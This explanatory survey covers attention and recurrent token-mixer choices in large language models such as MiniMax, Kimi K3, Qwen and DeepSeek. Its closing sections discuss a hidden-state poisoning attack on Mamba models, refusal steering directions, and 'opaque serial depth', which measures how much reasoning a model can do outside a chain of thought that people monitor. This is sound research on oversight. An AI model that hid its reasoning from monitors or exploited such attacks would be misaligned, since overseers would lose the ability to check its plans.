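Matched runs rarely exceed 50 billion parameters, but developers of the largest models must still choose token mixers, and some have changed their choice after seeing the results. MiniMax moved from linear to full to sparse attention in less than two years. Moonshot AI, Alibaba's Qwen team and Nvidia kept recurrent layers across model generations. These choices are evidence of how the layers perform at scale, but costs, chips and caution also influenced them.

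### MiniMax-01: linear attention at 456 billion parameters

MiniMax took up linear attention in late 2023, after talks with Zhong Yiran, a researcher who had worked on it since 2021 and had trained models of up to 15 billion parameters. 李 (2026) gives this account in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Zhong thought the method was almost certain to work at hundreds of billions of parameters, but guessed that the company's founder would have put the chance at about 50%. The attempt would take more than 80% of MiniMax's research and development resources.

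A 15-billion-parameter model with only linear attention came close to a Transformer. Larger ones did worse at finding a particular detail in a long text, a weakness that small matched models share, so the team put softmax attention back. After testing various ratios, it chose one softmax-attention layer for every seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. Zhong later described the hybrid as a fallback.

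Before training MiniMax-01, MiniMax trained about 3,700 smaller models to check whether the design would keep improving with size. It released MiniMax-01 in January 2025. The model has 456 billion parameters and accepts texts of up to 4 million tokens.

### Why M2 went back to full attention

MiniMax's next main model, M2, came out in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers. It has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained why the company chose full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

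MiniMax returned to full attention mainly because its tests of hybrid models had missed a problem. While it was developing MiniMax-01, hybrids looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH. At a larger scale, they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before. The team devised a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But the team had not run the experiments needed to find out whether the measure would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or what other weaknesses it had missed.

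MiniMax's return to full attention in M2 is therefore weaker evidence against hybrids than it may appear. MiniMax had closed the gap it measured but worried about others it had no way to measure. The original deficit does fit the theory, since a 32-layer hybrid with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer has only four layers that can look something up anywhere in the text. But Lightning Attention has no delta rule for overwriting old values, so the result may not apply to hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet (GDN) or Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) at a three-to-one ratio.

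Sun also listed engineering problems. Linear attention was much more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model with the same kind of layers, had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Software for running such models was less mature. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but a real service also has to reuse stored text and support speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Both are harder with a recurrent state, because the server may have to return to an earlier point in the text after the layer has overwritten the state from that point.

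Sun saw efficient attention purely as a way to save computation, and did not expect it to help a model learn more from each token. The Olmo Hybrid results, published later, suggest otherwise, because that hybrid reached the Transformer's loss with fewer tokens.

Many readers took the post to mean that efficient attention had failed. tscholak (2025), who was building hybrids at the time, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said so. Sun had written that the company was still working on efficient attention and that its benefits would grow as texts got longer.

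### Why long agent sessions changed the costs

Texts did get longer, largely because of agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading the results. When MiniMax-01 came out, a long context mostly meant a long document that the model read once. An agent's context is a growing record of its own work, as 李 points out, and every web page, file and error message adds to it.

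Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. If the server discarded its KV cache after every step, it would have to process 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 6,000, and so on, for a total of 10.1 million. If it keeps the cache, it processes each token only once, or 200,000 in all, but the cache takes up memory. At Llama-3-70B's cache size per token, this one session would end up occupying 66 GB, most of the memory of an H100 accelerator, even while the agent waited for a tool to finish.

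The scarce resource is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an accelerator. It holds both the model's weights and every session's cache, so a larger model leaves less room for caches, and each cache leaves less room for the others. Sparse attention alone does not ease the shortage, because it still stores the whole cache. Recurrent layers ease it only in proportion to the attention layers they replace.

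Developers face these costs during training as well as in their products. To train an agent by reinforcement learning, they run it through huge numbers of practice sessions. MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation use 30% to 40% of its research and development computing.

### M3 and M4: sparse attention

In June 2026 MiniMax released M3, which has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. MiniMax said in the announcement that it made the change for complex agent tasks. At a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth as much computation per token as the previous generation.

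Sun, who had explained the return to full attention, co-wrote the paper on M3's attention. This time the company ran a large matched test. Lai and colleagues trained a 109-billion-parameter model with sparse attention on 3 trillion tokens and compared it with a matched model that used grouped-query attention. The two did about equally well on benchmarks, and at a million tokens the sparse version was 14.2 times as fast at reading and 7.6 times as fast at generating. A gap in long-context retrieval remained. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention over a recurrent layer partly because it can reuse most of the existing software and hardware for softmax attention. It also avoids the loss of detail that had affected MiniMax-01.

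M4 followed on 3 December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses 66 billion of them for each token, and has sparse attention in all 68 layers. Its new version of sparse attention, MSA2, reduces storage as well as computation. *MiniMax M4 출시* (박, 2026) explains that all 128 query heads share one key-value head, and that a single vector of 256 numbers per token in each layer serves as both key and value. At 8 bits per number, the 68 layers store 68 × 256 = 17,408 bytes per token, or 17.4 GB for a million tokens. Llama-3-70B's cache would take 164 GB at the same precision.

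MiniMax also moved most of this cache out of HBM and onto solid-state drives, which are far larger and slower. Only frequently used blocks and the search index stay in HBM. To avoid waiting on the drives, the model chooses the blocks for each layer two layers in advance and loads them while it computes the layers in between. M4 reads 2,048 tokens, as M3 did, but in 128 blocks of 16 rather than 16 blocks of 128. The smaller blocks can pick out scattered passages more precisely, and each fills exactly one 4 KiB page on the drive.

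MiniMax attributes the design to China's limited supply of HBM. Huawei's 950DT chip has half the HBM capacity of Nvidia's GB300 and 13% of its computing power. MiniMax reports that, at 100 tokens per second per user, M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on the GB300. This comparison changes the model, the chip and the software together. M4 also uses fewer parameters per token than Kimi K3 (66 billion versus 104 billion), which makes it faster regardless of its attention mechanism. 박 notes that above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4's throughput falls below that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300.

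### Developers who kept recurrence

Moonshot AI went in the other direction. Its 2025 model, Kimi Linear, had 48 billion parameters and beat a full-attention model in a matched test. In July 2026 the company released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear with one new component in its feed-forward layers.

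K3 has 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with attention, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. A block of three KDA layers and one attention layer repeats 23 times, followed by a final attention layer. The attention layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values. Moonshot kept them to recover details that the KDA state loses, according to *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些*, 雷峰网's account of the technical report.

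Moonshot and its partners also had to solve problems that Sun had listed nine months earlier, including rounding. In Kimi Linear, some decay rates could become so small that their products fell outside the safe range of 16-bit numbers, so part of the computation had to run on slower code. K3 sets a lower limit on the decay rates, so the whole computation can run as ordinary matrix multiplications, which accelerators do fastest.

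The other problem was reusing text the server had already processed. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and a server saves work by processing it only once. This is easy with a KV cache, because its entries never change. A recurrent layer overwrites its state, so the server can resume only at points where it saved a copy. In Olmo Hybrid, one copy of a layer's state takes as much memory as the keys and values of about 270 tokens. Saving a copy every 64 tokens would therefore take about four times as much memory as an ordinary cache.

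Servers therefore saved the state only every few thousand tokens, so two requests with almost the same text might have no saved state to share. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models on servers, changed its cache for K3 so that it can save a state at a finer boundary inside a large block of memory. A new request continues from a copy of that state, leaving the original intact for others. LMSYS (2026), which works on the rival program SGLang, also had to rebuild its memory management and wrote that K3 breaks most of the assumptions behind such software.

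Moonshot AI reports in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor K2, and attributes the gain to the new architecture together with better data and training recipes. The figure doesn't isolate KDA's contribution, because K3 also introduced Attention Residuals and a sparser choice of experts (the sub-networks in its feed-forward layers, of which each token uses only a few).

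In October 2026 the company released K3.1 Pro, which has the same layers as K3 but much more post-training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. So a model with recurrence in three quarters of its layers can do almost as well as the best closed models at the kind of work where Sun had worried that hybrids might have hidden weaknesses. The same model with full attention might still have done better, since extensive post-training can make up for a weakness in the layers.

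Alibaba's Qwen team has used GDN in three layers out of four since Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2025. The Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 hybrids followed, and the largest Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters. Nvidia found in 2024 tests that a Mamba-2 hybrid was as good as a Transformer. It later built its Nemotron 3 models from Mamba-2 layers and a smaller number of attention layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists them at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters.

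### Sparse attention at DeepSeek, and recurrence combined with it

The Chinese company DeepSeek kept softmax attention and made it sparse. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), used in its V3.2 model, selects individual tokens, whereas MiniMax's method selects blocks. Selecting tokens is more precise, but the search takes a lot of computation because many small search heads must each score every earlier token. *MISA (2026)* describes a router that runs only 8 of the usual 64 heads for each token. With this router and no further training, V3.2 stayed within half a point of its original average on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses a newer sparse design.

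DSA also spread to other developers. The Chinese company Zhipu AI adopted it in GLM-5 and later combined it with KDA, a recurrent layer developed by a different company than DSA, in GLM-5.3-Flash. Of that model's 45 layers, 34 use KDA and 11 use a version of DSA. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, pairs GDN with the Qwen team's own sparse attention. In both models, sparse attention fills the role of the full-attention layers that MiniMax once kept as a fallback.

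| Model | Released | Token mixers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 7 linear : 1 full |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | 3 GDN : 1 full |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 62 full |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Sparse |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Sparse |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 57 sparse, 3 other |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 KDA, 24 full |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 3 GDN : 1 sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 34 KDA, 11 sparse |
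| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 68 sparse |

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

The companies with the strongest public models disclose almost nothing about the token mixers in those models. Raschka's gallery of 102 models up to September 2026 includes the open-weight models gpt-oss, from OpenAI, and Gemma, from Google, but no Claude or Gemini model and nothing from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 series. Gpt-oss and Gemma 3 combine full attention with local attention over recent tokens, but OpenAI and Google may use different layers in their closed models.

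Context length doesn't show which architecture a closed model uses either. MiniMax describes a context of a million tokens as standard among leading closed models, but M4 reaches that length with sparse layers and K3 with mostly recurrent ones. Because outsiders can't count closed models as evidence for or against any architecture, the evidence from deployment comes mainly from developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese companies with limited access to HBM.

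### What the choices are evidence of

The firmest conclusion is that both sparse attention and recurrent layers can support a leading open-weight model. In MiniMax's own comparison, M4, which uses sparse attention in every layer, ranks first among open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks. K3.1 Pro, in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent, leads on the other three. The scores do not show which design is better, because the two models also differ in data, size and post-training, and some of the comparisons are uneven. On Code Arena, for example, 박 points out that M4's score comes from an automatic grader and its rivals' scores come from human votes.

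All the hybrids in the table keep some layers that store a separate record of every token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey by researchers at Alibaba, finds the same reliance on explicit retrieval in its comparison of 11 leading open-weight models. This pattern is better evidence than any single release because it holds across companies whose designs otherwise differ and agrees with the controlled tests of recall. The survey also finds growing diversity among 59 releases from 14 model families, but it does not attribute differences in quality to the type of attention.

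The choices also reflect the hardware each company can get. MiniMax designed M4 around a shortage of HBM, and a company with plenty of it would gain less from moving the cache to drives. In *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot likewise presents KDA as one of the ways it built K3 with limited computing power. Its own code for KDA reads text 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the standard version on Nvidia's H20 chip. The company has not disclosed how many chips or training tokens K3 took, as 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes, so outsiders cannot compare K3's efficiency with that of other models. If memory became cheaper, the case for all these designs would weaken even if their quality stayed the same.

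Cautious developers favour what they already know. A company that puts most of its resources into one training run has good reason to choose full attention, whose risks are familiar, even if it suspects that a hybrid would do as well. For the same reason, a company that has written fast code for a recurrent layer and fixed its precision problems has reason to keep that layer. An architecture's popularity is also poor evidence of its quality, because developers copy one another. Yandex's adoption of KDA is stronger evidence, because the company first tested it against GDN in its own models.

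Failed experiments are the least documented part of this history. MiniMax had also tried to convert a full-attention model to sliding-window attention by making the change and then continuing pretraining. The team tried windows in whole layers and in only some heads of each layer, and both versions got noticeably worse as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the heads that retrieve and copy earlier text form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. MiniMax described this experiment only because users had asked about the sliding-window code, which the company had accidentally left in the M2 release.

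## Should the Transformer be treated as the default?

With MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro leading the open-weight models, a Transformer with full attention is no longer the obvious choice at the largest scale. People can still call it the default in three senses: the architecture a developer picks for a new model without a reason to do otherwise, the baseline against which researchers measure alternatives, or the kind of model researchers assume when they study "language models".

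### What counts as a Transformer

The answer depends partly on the word. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like" model will hold the state of the art on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the wager, at one point put the chance at 64%. A commenter there asked about hybrids such as Jamba, and the answer for such models depends on the definition:

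| A Transformer is a model that… | Llama-3-70B | Kimi K3 | Pure GDN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses attention and no recurrence | Yes | No | No |
| has softmax attention in at least some layers | Yes | Yes | No |
| stacks blocks of a token mixer and a feed-forward layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the last two definitions, a hybrid is just a modified Transformer. A GDN head uses the same query, key and value maps as an attention head, so Merrill and colleagues could put it straight into Olmo 3's blocks. Mamba-2 normally has no separate feed-forward layer, and it did better in their tests once they added one. Under the loosest definition, Frankle could hardly lose his wager with Rush. Under the strictest, outsiders cannot settle the wager, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the token mixers of their best models. The narrower question for a designer is whether every token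 mixer should be attention.

### The first choice for a new model

Merrill and colleagues argue for what they call the Expressivity Thesis, which holds that designers should choose the architecture that can represent as many natural problems as possible, provided that it still trains well at scale. Training well means that the network is differentiable and signals can pass through its layers in both directions without being lost. Scale is the stricter condition. Unless a standard conjecture is false, a model that could solve every problem in P (those solvable in polynomial time) could not process long texts in parallel, so training it on trillions of tokens would be impractical. The thesis therefore favours the most expressive architecture among those that are about as parallel as attention. By their theorems, a hybrid with GDN layers that can swap stored values meets this criterion better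 than the Transformer does.

The classical objection is that a flexible learner fits the noise in its data. Suppose eight noisy measurements lie close to a straight line. A curve with eight free coefficients can pass through all of them but swing far from the line between points. A straight line, with two coefficients, misses each point slightly but predicts new ones better. Merrill and colleagues reply that deep networks already tend towards simple solutions, so designers can leave the choice among solutions to the optimiser.

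That reply is plausible for pretraining, where the data are so plentiful that accidents matter little, but it is less safe as a general rule. Slutzky and colleagues showed that a few correctly labelled training sequences can stop a state-space model from finding the simple solution, and small Transformers often learned the wrong grammar rule when training stopped early. The test of negative eigenvalues supports only part of the thesis, because the extra expressivity neither visibly harmed nor visibly helped the larger models.

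The practical objection is that a new architecture may have weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for, which is largely why MiniMax went back to full attention for M2. It also has costs that appear only after pretraining. Merrill and colleagues measured the cost of switching off compilation, the optimisation that had lowered Olmo Hybrid's scores, on a machine with eight A100 accelerators, in tokens per second:

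| Text length | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid, compiled | Olmo Hybrid, not compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 2,164 | 3,077 | 1,565 |
| 32K tokens | 1,247 | 1,422 | 1,066 |

So the hybrid was faster than the Transformer on paper but slower in the setting it needed. It still used less accelerator time overall for long texts, because its smaller memory lets more sessions share each accelerator. Generating text for a planned reinforcement-learning run at 32K tokens would take about 74,000 accelerator-hours with Olmo 3 and 59,000 with the uncompiled hybrid. But Olmo 3 stores separate keys and values for every attention head, and a Transformer that shared them would need less memory. The hybrid's slowdown may also be temporary, since storing the state at 32 bits fixed the scores too.

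There is no comparable case for dropping attention altogether. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, has about as many parameters as Olmo Hybrid and was trained on about as many tokens, though on different data. On the RULER long-text tasks, Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 at 4K tokens and 4.7 at 32K, while Olmo Hybrid scored 92.7 and 86.4.

For a new model meant for long texts or long agent sessions, a hybrid with attention in about a quarter of its layers now seems a reasonable first choice, if the developer has the engineering capacity. For short texts or a small team, the Transformer remains the safer choice. Many open-weight developers have already moved to hybrids. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, includes IBM's Granite 4 among his examples and describes a trend that seems to be "getting adopted everywhere at once".

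### The hardware lottery

Attention may have led for so long partly because it suits the hardware it runs on. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to depart from established approaches, so good ideas can look like failures.

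Attention suits current chips very well. Training it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and Nvidia's accelerators contain special units, called Tensor Cores, for exactly that. A classical recurrent network, which works one step at a time, leaves most of those units idle. Mamba-2 avoids this, but only with carefully written kernels, the small programs that run on the accelerator. NVIDIA (2026) describes three that it optimised with engineers at the trading firm Jane Street:

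1. The first keeps a running sum of the logarithms of the decay factors. With factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the sums are −0.69, −0.92 and −1.61. The decay between any two tokens is then one subtraction away. From the first token to the third it is exp(−1.61 + 0.69), or 0.4, which equals 0.8 × 0.5.
2. The second uses matrix multiplication to carry the state from one chunk of text to the next.
3. The third adds the contribution of that state to an attention-like comparison of the tokens within each chunk.

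Hooker's idea explains a good deal here. Mamba-2 dropped the separate decay rates of the original Mamba so that its recurrence could be computed as matrix multiplication. The hardware that favoured attention over recurrence therefore also influenced which kind of recurrence spread. DeltaNet went three years without a parallel training algorithm, a delay caused by missing software rather than any known defect in the layer. Kernel writers are still finding large speed gains. Moonshot AI offers its faster KDA code as a direct replacement for the KDA code in an existing open-source library, so earlier speed tests that used the old code understated how fast KDA could run.

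The hardware lottery does not fully explain the Transformer's lead, though. Recurrent layers trail attention most clearly on recall, and faster kernels cannot restore a detail that a fixed-size state has overwritten. Hardware also no longer favours only attention, since the shortage of fast memory is a reason to choose layers with a small state.

### The baseline for comparison

Researchers still need a Transformer as a control, but the choice of Transformer affects the result. Olmo Hybrid's lead on long text, for example, is partly due to comparing it with a Transformer that uses sliding-window attention. The training recipe can also affect the comparison. The hybrid's weaker results on competition maths after post-training could come from its architecture or from a recipe made for Olmo 3, and only tuning the recipe separately for each model could tell the two apart.

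Some developers already use a hybrid as the control instead of a full-attention model. Yandex compared KDA with GDN this way, which could show which recurrent layer was better but could not reveal a weakness that both hybrids share. MiniMax noticed its hybrids' poor multi-hop reasoning by comparing them with full attention, so a full-attention control is worth including whenever a developer cannot predict what might go wrong.

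### Research that assumes attention

Findings about how Transformers work depend on attention to different degrees, and those based on reading attention weights depend on it most. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that many interpretability techniques do not directly apply to Mamba and RWKV. It lists open questions about how recurrent states store information, whether they pack several concepts into overlapping directions, and how to trace a cause through a long series of state updates.

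Tools that read only the residual stream have done better. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced three findings from Transformers on Mamba and RWKV:

- Adding a steering vector changes a model's behaviour. Researchers compute it by averaging the difference between the model's internal vectors on examples with and without the behaviour, such as factual and made-up answers.
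- A simple learned map can turn the vectors of a middle layer into next-token predictions, which improve from layer to layer.
- A simple classifier can read the right answer from inside a model that fine-tuning has taught to give a wrong one.

Replacing attention is one of several ways in which current models differ from the ones researchers have studied most. Feed-forward experts are another, and like recurrent layers they make findings harder to transfer. With or without recurrence, changing a vector in one layer of such a model can change which experts later layers select, which makes the result less clear than it was in the same experiment on a small dense Transformer.

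Theories also differ in which architectures they cover. The TC⁰ limit applies to the Transformer and Mamba but not to GDN with negative eigenvalues, so a researcher who uses it to argue that a model cannot follow a long series of swaps has to check which recurrent layer the model uses.

Safety results have the least evidence behind them. Merrill and colleagues say they did not consider how switching to a hybrid affects safety, and propose comparing the safety evaluations of Olmo Hybrid and Transformers in future. One known difference is vulnerability to attack. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that adversarial text can make a Mamba model and a hybrid lose earlier context, while the Transformers they tested withstood the attack.

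The nearest evidence on refusal comes from masked diffusion models, another alternative to ordinary language models, which start from a text of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found one direction inside such a model that controls whether it refuses harmful requests, in both English and Chinese. The same direction had no effect on a model that writes one token after another. The paper concludes that steerable representations depend on the architecture, but the failed transfer is weak evidence for this, because independently trained models generally arrange their internal vectors differently even when they share an architecture. More usefully, the method worked again once researchers extracted a new direction from the new model. Together with the steering results on Mamba and RWKV, this gives some reason to expect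 refusal steering to work on hybrids, though it would still need to be tested on them.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

One safety argument depends directly on the Transformer's structure. People who oversee AI systems read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, for signs of mistakes or harmful plans. In a Transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, and it can return to the first layer only when the model writes a token and reads it. A computation with too many dependent steps for one pass through the layers must therefore go through text that people can inspect.

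*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of basic operations that a system can perform between two points that people can read. Each operation takes at most two numbers, but operations can run in parallel, so summing *n* numbers takes a chain of only log₂ *n* steps. A neuron that multiplies four inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For Google's Gemma 3 Transformers, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest.

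Brown-Cohen and colleagues then worked out how the depth grows, with *L* layers, *T* tokens and vectors of *D* numbers:

$$\text{Transformer: } O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big) \qquad \text{recurrent network: } O\big((L+T)\log D\big)$$

With 32 layers and 32,768 tokens, a path through the Transformer takes 32 steps, because attention lets it move any distance forward as it climbs each layer. A path through the recurrent network can also step through every token, for a total of 32,800 steps. They therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep the chain of thought informative.

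This bound fits classical recurrent networks much better than the linear layers in current hybrids. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that depth is a property of the function a network computes, not of how a server runs it. Linear updates can be combined in pairs, so a million of them take about 20 rounds. Mamba's depth is therefore higher than a Transformer's by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the text length, and DeltaNet's is higher by somewhat more. The paper classes both increases as moderate.

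For an ordinary Transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where *d* is the length of the token vector and *S* the length of the text. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,560. Lengthening the text 32-fold adds only 160, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Their operations are more powerful than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which is why they arrive at 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3. Figures from the two papers are not comparable.

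Kimi K3 has much greater depth per layer than most of the Transformers Sheffield and colleagues compare it with. They find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacking more layers. One reason is that KDA's updates don't depend on the state, so the chain of computation is long but very simple.

Even a simple chain of state updates can do work that would be useful to monitor. A GDN layer with negative eigenvalues can track a long series of swaps without writing out any steps, whereas a Transformer that wrote out each step would leave a record that anyone could check. Kimi Linear, the design that K3 scales up, lacks negative eigenvalues.

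Other designs raise the depth much more, and some of them use attention throughout. A looped Transformer runs its layers several times before producing each token. Latent reasoning, as in Meta's Coconut, feeds the final vector back into the first layer in place of a written token. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines many tokens at once, passes both vectors and tokens from one round to the next.

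| Design | Opaque serial depth compared with an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|
| Mamba, DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention | Moderately higher |
| Transformer looped *k* times | *k* times as high |
| Classical recurrent network | Grows in proportion to text length |
| Latent reasoning over 1,000 steps | 1,000 times as high |
| DiffusionGemma | 28.6 times or 1.1 times as high |

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives DiffusionGemma a depth of 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between rounds, and 23,571 if people can. The matching Gemma 4 model has a depth of 21,235. The result therefore depends on a judgement about what is readable, which Sheffield and colleagues try to settle before training starts. In their scheme, a token counts as readable if it got its meaning from pretraining on human-understandable material, and if the developer has neither added new symbols without such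 a meaning nor retrained the model to treat tokens as another kind of data.

That rule ignores how training changes the text. Reinforcement learning could make a chain of thought illegible without changing the measured depth. The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth mainly because each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which add 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

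Depth also limits what a model can compute, but a model may not use all the depth it has. Small Transformers in the Olmo Hybrid tests failed at tracking problems that their layers could in principle handle, and a deep model may leave most of its depth unused. Models of similar depth can also differ in how hard they are to monitor. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, although OpenAI's chief scientist says that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that greater depth may have contributed but regard the cause as unclear.

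Testing what models can solve without writing out intermediate steps would address the real concern more directly, but the results depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities, and they are available only after training. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would suit such a test well. Researchers could give both models the same problems under this condition and count how many dependent steps each gets right.
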